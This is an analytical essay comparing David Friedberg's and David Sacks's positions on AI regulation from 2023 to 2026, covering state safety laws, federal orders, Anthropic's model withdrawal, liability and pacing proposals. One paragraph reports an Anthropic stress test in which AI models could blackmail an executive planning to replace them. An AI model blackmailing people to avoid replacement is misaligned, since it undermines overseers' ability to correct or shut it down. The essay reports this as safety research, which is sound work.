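| California, SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, annual audit, incident reports within 72 hours, no release at unreasonable risk |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours, fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
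| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar to the other two, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These laws address some of Friedberg's objections. They rely mainly on disclosure, and developers can write their own safety frameworks instead of following a method chosen by the state. New York's law applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and California imposes its heaviest duties only on companies above the same threshold. A start-up therefore avoids most of the burden, even if cheaper computing lets it train a very large model.

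Friedberg's central objection still applies, because the laws impose duties before anyone is hurt. The Illinois audits will add to it, since outsiders will check companies' procedures. State requirements also form a patchwork, though the differences are small so far. A company that discovers a serious incident may have 72 hours to tell New York and 15 days to tell California. It can meet both deadlines by working to the shorter one, but a future state could ask for different information or define an incident differently.

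### Should states wait for Congress?

Supporters of state action mostly accept that a good federal law would be better. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *In Support of SB 1047*, wrote that everyone agreed on this, but that there was essentially no chance of one soon. Wiener made the same argument, saying in a statement that Fortune quoted that California had "repeatedly stepped in" where Congress had failed to act, as on data privacy and social media.

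California is also well placed to act, since by Newsom's count it is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Its legislators learned from their first attempt and, after the veto and the experts' work, produced a lighter law. That fits poorly with Friedberg's view that politicians do not know what they are regulating.

The hosts argued over car emissions as a precedent. Palihapitiya said that California's separate standards had badly damaged manufacturers' profits. Calacanis replied that they had cleared the smog over Los Angeles and pushed companies to make cleaner cars. Both can be true. When a market as large as California sets a rule, companies may follow it everywhere, including in states whose voters had no say, which supports Friedberg's point about state borders. But the harms that SB 53 addresses would cross those borders too, and Friedberg's preferred solution depends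 on Congress, which had not passed a national standard by December 2026.

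## Friedberg and Sacks compared, 2023 to 2026

The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group critical of David Sacks, names him as the author of Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws. Friedberg had wanted the same result from Congress. The two have agreed on most questions of AI policy since at least November 2023, when both used *All-In* to attack Biden's order. But they gave different reasons, which affect how each talks about the AI companies.

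### Who argued what in episode 152

The transcript doesn't label speakers, but the hosts used one another's names often enough to show who made some of the points. Another host credits Friedberg with the complaint about watermarking. Sacks made the "pre-crime" charge and most of the argument that big technology companies had lobbied for the order to shut out open-source rivals.

Sacks mainly warned about what would follow the order, which told many agencies to write rules or guidance. He expected these to pile up until companies could no longer keep track and begged for a single regulator. He thought Washington would then create a "federal software commission", as it had created one agency for communications and another for drugs. Because every technology company was adding AI to its products, he said, this agency would end up regulating all software, and two founders in a garage would need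 permission to start.

Congress has created no such commission, and Trump revoked the order before the agencies could produce the overlapping rules that Sacks described. Sacks set no deadline, so his forecast could still come true, and part of it already looks perceptive. In September 2026, as state laws multiplied, OpenAI called on Congress for mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*. But OpenAI also backed four California bills at the same time, which a company desperate to escape overlapping regulators would be unlikely to do.

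Friedberg agreed with Sacks in the episode and went further. In a passage that is almost certainly his, because it repeats his phrase "systems and methods", he said the order gave agencies authority to enter private servers and run audits. The order required companies to send in reports but did not give agencies that authority.

Friedberg mostly thought that officials did not understand the technology, while Sacks thought that companies were too good at influencing officials to write rules in their favor. Expert advice should improve the rules if the problem is ignorance, but it may make them worse if the problem is regulatory capture, because many of the experts work for the companies that stand to gain.

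### Their government roles

Sacks became Trump's AI and crypto czar in January 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 working days a year. By December 2025 he also chaired the president's science and technology council, as Hugh Hewitt's *David Sacks, President Trump's Czar On AI* (2025) records. On 26 March 2026 he told Bloomberg that he had used up his allotted days as czar and would co-chair the council with Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser. According to *David Sacks is done as AI czar* (2026), this would put him much further from the centre of power, because the council only advises.

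The press has used different titles for Sacks because he left a policy job and kept an advisory one. A day before that interview, Friedberg was appointed to the same council, which Sacks helps to lead.

Sacks also said that day that Congress could pass a bipartisan AI law within months, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Tech Adviser Sees Path to AI Bill That Even Democrats Like* (2026). More than eight months later, Congress had not passed one.

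Sacks does not always follow the president. In June 2026, Trump hinted that he liked the idea of government stakes in AI companies, and Sacks publicly opposed it (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*).

### The Washington summit

The podcast's ties to the administration began before Friedberg's appointment, with the AI summit it co-hosted in July 2025. All-In released the president's 54-minute speech and conversations with four members of his cabinet.

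The event centred on Trump's AI Action Plan. Sacks had helped to produce the plan as a government official, and he was also a host of the show presenting it. Friedberg had no government post at the time. According to Fortune (2025), he told the audience that AI was "not destroying jobs" and that the media ignored the "immense job creation underway". Vice President JD Vance warned from the same stage against regulating "ourselves to death".

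Agreement between *All-In* and the administration therefore does not amount to two independent opinions, though that doesn't make either man's arguments wrong. The show also benefits from access to officials, which it would risk by attacking them. The most informative moments are therefore those when the administration acted against the hosts' own principles.

### June 2026: licensing in practice

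By June 2026, Trump had issued a new order with a voluntary framework under which AI companies would give the government access to certain advanced models up to 30 days before release. Defending light regulation on television that month, Sacks said that an "FDA for AI" could make America lose the race with China. "We're only six to nine months ahead", he said, in remarks that Moriarty reported.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The models returned on 1 July, but Fortune observed that the rules for future models were still unclear. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. In October 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published in Lawfare, a publication on law and national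 security, called the result a de facto licensing system.

This was a much heavier intervention than the one Friedberg had attacked in 2023. Under Biden's order, a developer could file its reports and carry on, whereas Anthropic lost the use of two finished products for 19 days because of an agency's decision. Anyone who objects to government control before harm occurs should object more strongly to that than to a reporting requirement.

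The 19 June episode of *All-In* spent almost 28 minutes on "Behind the scenes of Anthropic's Fable ban", followed by 13 minutes in which Anthropic's model Claude "psychoanalyzes" the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, according to its running order (All-In, 2026). The episode also discussed how some technology leaders claim moral authority to control progress, according to Shortform's *World's First Trillionaire, Anthropic Fable Banned, The New Oligarchs, Iran Peace Deal* (2026). No remark on the ban is reliably attributed to Friedberg, so it is unclear whether he applied his 2023 standard to a government he now advises.

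A thirty-day delay would take up between a ninth and a sixth of the lead, using Sacks's figure of six to nine months. But each model would wait only once, between completion and release, and the developer could work on the next one in the meantime. The lead in released products would therefore shrink by a month and stay there, unless the wait also held up research.

The lead also depends on chips. Sacks was instrumental in the deal that let Nvidia and AMD sell AI chips to China, according to the Revolving Door Project, although China has so far stopped its companies from buying them. Supporters argue that such sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. They may be right, but someone who thinks every month counts needs to explain why selling chips to a rival would shorten the lead less than testing a model would.

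### Sacks's case against Anthropic

Sacks's most distinctive claim is that AI companies, above all Anthropic, frighten the public to win rules that protect them. The podcast's hosts had already argued about this in July, when they discussed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development. StationLM's *Chip Stocks Crash, $20B Fund Margin Called, Frontier Labs* (2026) presents the letter as coming from Anthropic and OpenAI, and reports that the hosts debated whether it was sincere or a strategy for regulatory capture. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it. Employees often have a financial interest because they own shares, but a staff petition is weaker evidence of corporate strategy than a company proposal.

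In August Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, answered that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. In his own reply, Amodei conceded that AI companies had not fully delivered on their promises, but denied that his message was disproportionately negative and rejected the charge of regulatory capture.

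The proposal behind the quarrel came from Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who called on 14 July for an American-led standards body for the most advanced models. Lawfare compared it to FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. FINRA's members pay for it, a federal agency supervises it, and brokers who deal with the public generally have to join. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was reportedly involved in reviewing a version of the plan, so Sacks was attacking an idea that part of the administration was taking seriously.

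Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026) reported that Sacks called the plan a "Trojan horse of a FINRA for AI" on the *All-In* episode of 21 August. Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026) sets out his argument in more detail. Roughly, he argues that the body would start with voluntary standards and tests before release, but government would then make the tests compulsory and new models would have to queue. The established companies would help to write the tests, and in the name of fairness the same tests would apply to open models, which could not pass them by design. Open models would then disappear, and the companies that keep their models closed would face less competition.

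The step from voluntary to compulsory is plausible, and FINRA is an example of how a private body can acquire the force of law. Sacks's claim about open models is harder to judge because it depends on which kind of test the body adopts, and nobody had written the tests. An open-weight model would usually fail a test of whether users can remove its safeguards, because anyone can retrain it, but that test would measure a real difference in risk. A test that required the developer to monitor every user would exclude open models regardless of their capabilities.

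Sacks's evidence of scaremongering is mixed. He cites Amodei's warning in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years. He treats it as unsubstantiated, but the period runs until 2030. He also cites an Anthropic experiment that put AI models in a fictional company and gave them the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace them. Sacks complains that the researchers went through more than 200 prompts to get an alarming result. Anthropic acknowledged that the scenario was contrived, but engineers who test for failure look for conditions that produce it. His objection to how the result reached the public is stronger, because television viewers could easily mistake a stress test for ordinary behaviour.

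Shortform also reports complaints on the show that Anthropic's seven founders had given 80% of their shares to an opaque charitable trust. If that is right, it weakens the idea that they want protection from competition to get rich, although other shareholders would still benefit. Motive may matter less than Sacks suggests. The economist Bruce Yandle pointed out in 1983 that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists for moral reasons and the bootleggers because the bans brought them customers. Knowing whether a rule's supporters are sincere or selfish is therefore not enough to tell whether the rule is good or whether it favors incumbents.

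Summify's page on the same episode (2026) describes an alternative modelled on the American film industry, which rates its own films without reporting to government. Self-rating would remove the official who might make a voluntary standard compulsory. But film ratings work because cinemas follow them and because a mistaken rating does little harm. An AI version would need someone, perhaps the cloud companies, to reject models that failed.

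### Friedberg on self-improving AI

Friedberg made a different kind of argument in the August episode. Shortform credits him with saying that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems without human help, would make traditional oversight obsolete. A laboratory would need only chips, power and an internet connection, so it could move to whichever country regulated it least. Under heavy regulation, America would therefore lose both the expertise and the ability to oversee it.

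The attribution comes from a machine-written summary, but it fits what Friedberg said in April 2023, when he argued that programmers could leave the country. The newer argument depends on fewer people leaving. If the summary is right, he also takes seriously the possibility that worries the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier", but draws the opposite conclusion from it. Sacks treats much of the talk of danger as a sales technique.

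The argument is weakest on chips. The most advanced ones come from a few suppliers, and the United States already restricts their export, so a laboratory that moved abroad to escape American rules might still need American permission to buy them. Friedberg's reasoning also supports more regulation than he seems to want. If keeping laboratories in America matters partly because the government can oversee them there, then the government needs some way of knowing what they are doing, and Biden's reporting rule provided one while placing a fairly light burden on them.

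### The Diary of a CEO interview

Ten days later Friedberg gave a fuller account of his views in *Top White House Advisor* (2026), an interview of just over two hours with the British podcaster Steven Bartlett on The Diary Of A CEO. The title overstates his role, as he is a volunteer on an advisory council. He argued that nobody can stop AI, that open-weight models will spread its gains beyond a few companies, and that better defences should deal with misuse. He also said that falling wages combined with rising unemployment would be a "red flag" that called for a change of policy.

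Asking for both signs together makes economic sense because pay and employment should both fall if employers need fewer workers, whereas a shortage of workers would push pay up. But an ordinary recession also reduces demand for labour, so the two signs alone could not show that AI was responsible. Economists would have to check whether the losses were concentrated in the jobs that AI does well. Even so, the condition improves on his remarks at the Washington summit because it specifies what evidence would change his mind.

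A government that waited for bad labour figures would have no warning of security risks such as an engineered virus or an attack on a power grid, which could come at a time of full employment and rising pay. Friedberg did not offer a comparable red flag for such risks.

He relies on defences against those risks, but he wrongly said that DNA printing has no constraints. Companies that make DNA to order have screened requests for dangerous sequences for years, many of them voluntarily. Biden's 2023 order told the White House science office to create a screening framework and told agencies that fund biological research to make its use a condition of their grants. The framework came out in April 2024 and also covered makers of benchtop DNA printers. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it. One of the California bills that OpenAI backed in September 2026 would require AI models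 to follow federal screening standards.

He would have been right to call the constraints patchy. Conditions on federal grants do not apply to buyers who spend private money, and a voluntary scheme does not cover suppliers who stay out of it. Someone looking for a dangerous sequence needs only one careless seller. This gap is awkward for his position because screening is the sort of defence he recommends, and the obvious way to close the gap is to require every seller to screen before anyone is hurt.

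### Liability and the November proposals

In September 2026, Sacks made his own case for regulating outcomes by arguing for product liability instead of prior approval. Under product liability, a manufacturer pays for injuries caused by a defect in its product, such as an unsafe design or a missing warning. He had already said on the August episode that existing liability law gave companies a reason to behave responsibly.

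This differs from Friedberg's 2025 proposal that states imprison someone whose AI kills a person. Criminal law punishes individuals and usually requires proof of a guilty mind or serious carelessness. Product liability is civil, falls on the company, and in some cases applies even to a careful manufacturer, so it would cover many more accidents. It would also give developers a stronger reason to test their models, because the company's money is at stake. Neither approach solves the problem of harm too large for the company to pay for.

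Open-weight models, which both men favour, complicate Sacks's version because he would need to say whether developers should be liable for harm caused by models that users have altered. American courts generally do not hold a manufacturer responsible if someone else substantially altered the product and the alteration caused the injury. A developer could use that defence when a user had removed a model's safeguards. If courts accept it, victims may have nobody to sue who can pay. If courts instead decide that the developer should have expected the change, releasing an open model becomes very risky.

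Amodei proposed a rival approach in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor, but he opposed a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Friedberg is not known to have taken a public position on it.

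The capture charge is weaker here than it was against the standards body in one respect, because the duties would fall on Anthropic itself. A rule for the leaders can still protect them if each challenger comes under it on catching up. Sacks's worry about China is a better objection, because this wait, unlike one before release, would hold up research. Take his estimate of America's lead, and suppose that each generation of models loses the full wait while Chinese developers lose nothing:

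Shortest lead, longest wait: 6 months ÷ 3 months = 2 generations

Longest lead, shortest wait: 9 months ÷ 2 months = 4.5 generations

On those assumptions, the lead would be gone after two to five generations. In practice it should last longer, because researchers could keep working with their older models during the wait and the rule would apply only to large jumps in ability. But Amodei's plan needs either a bigger lead than Sacks believes exists or some agreement with China, and Friedberg has considered international coordination naive since 2023.
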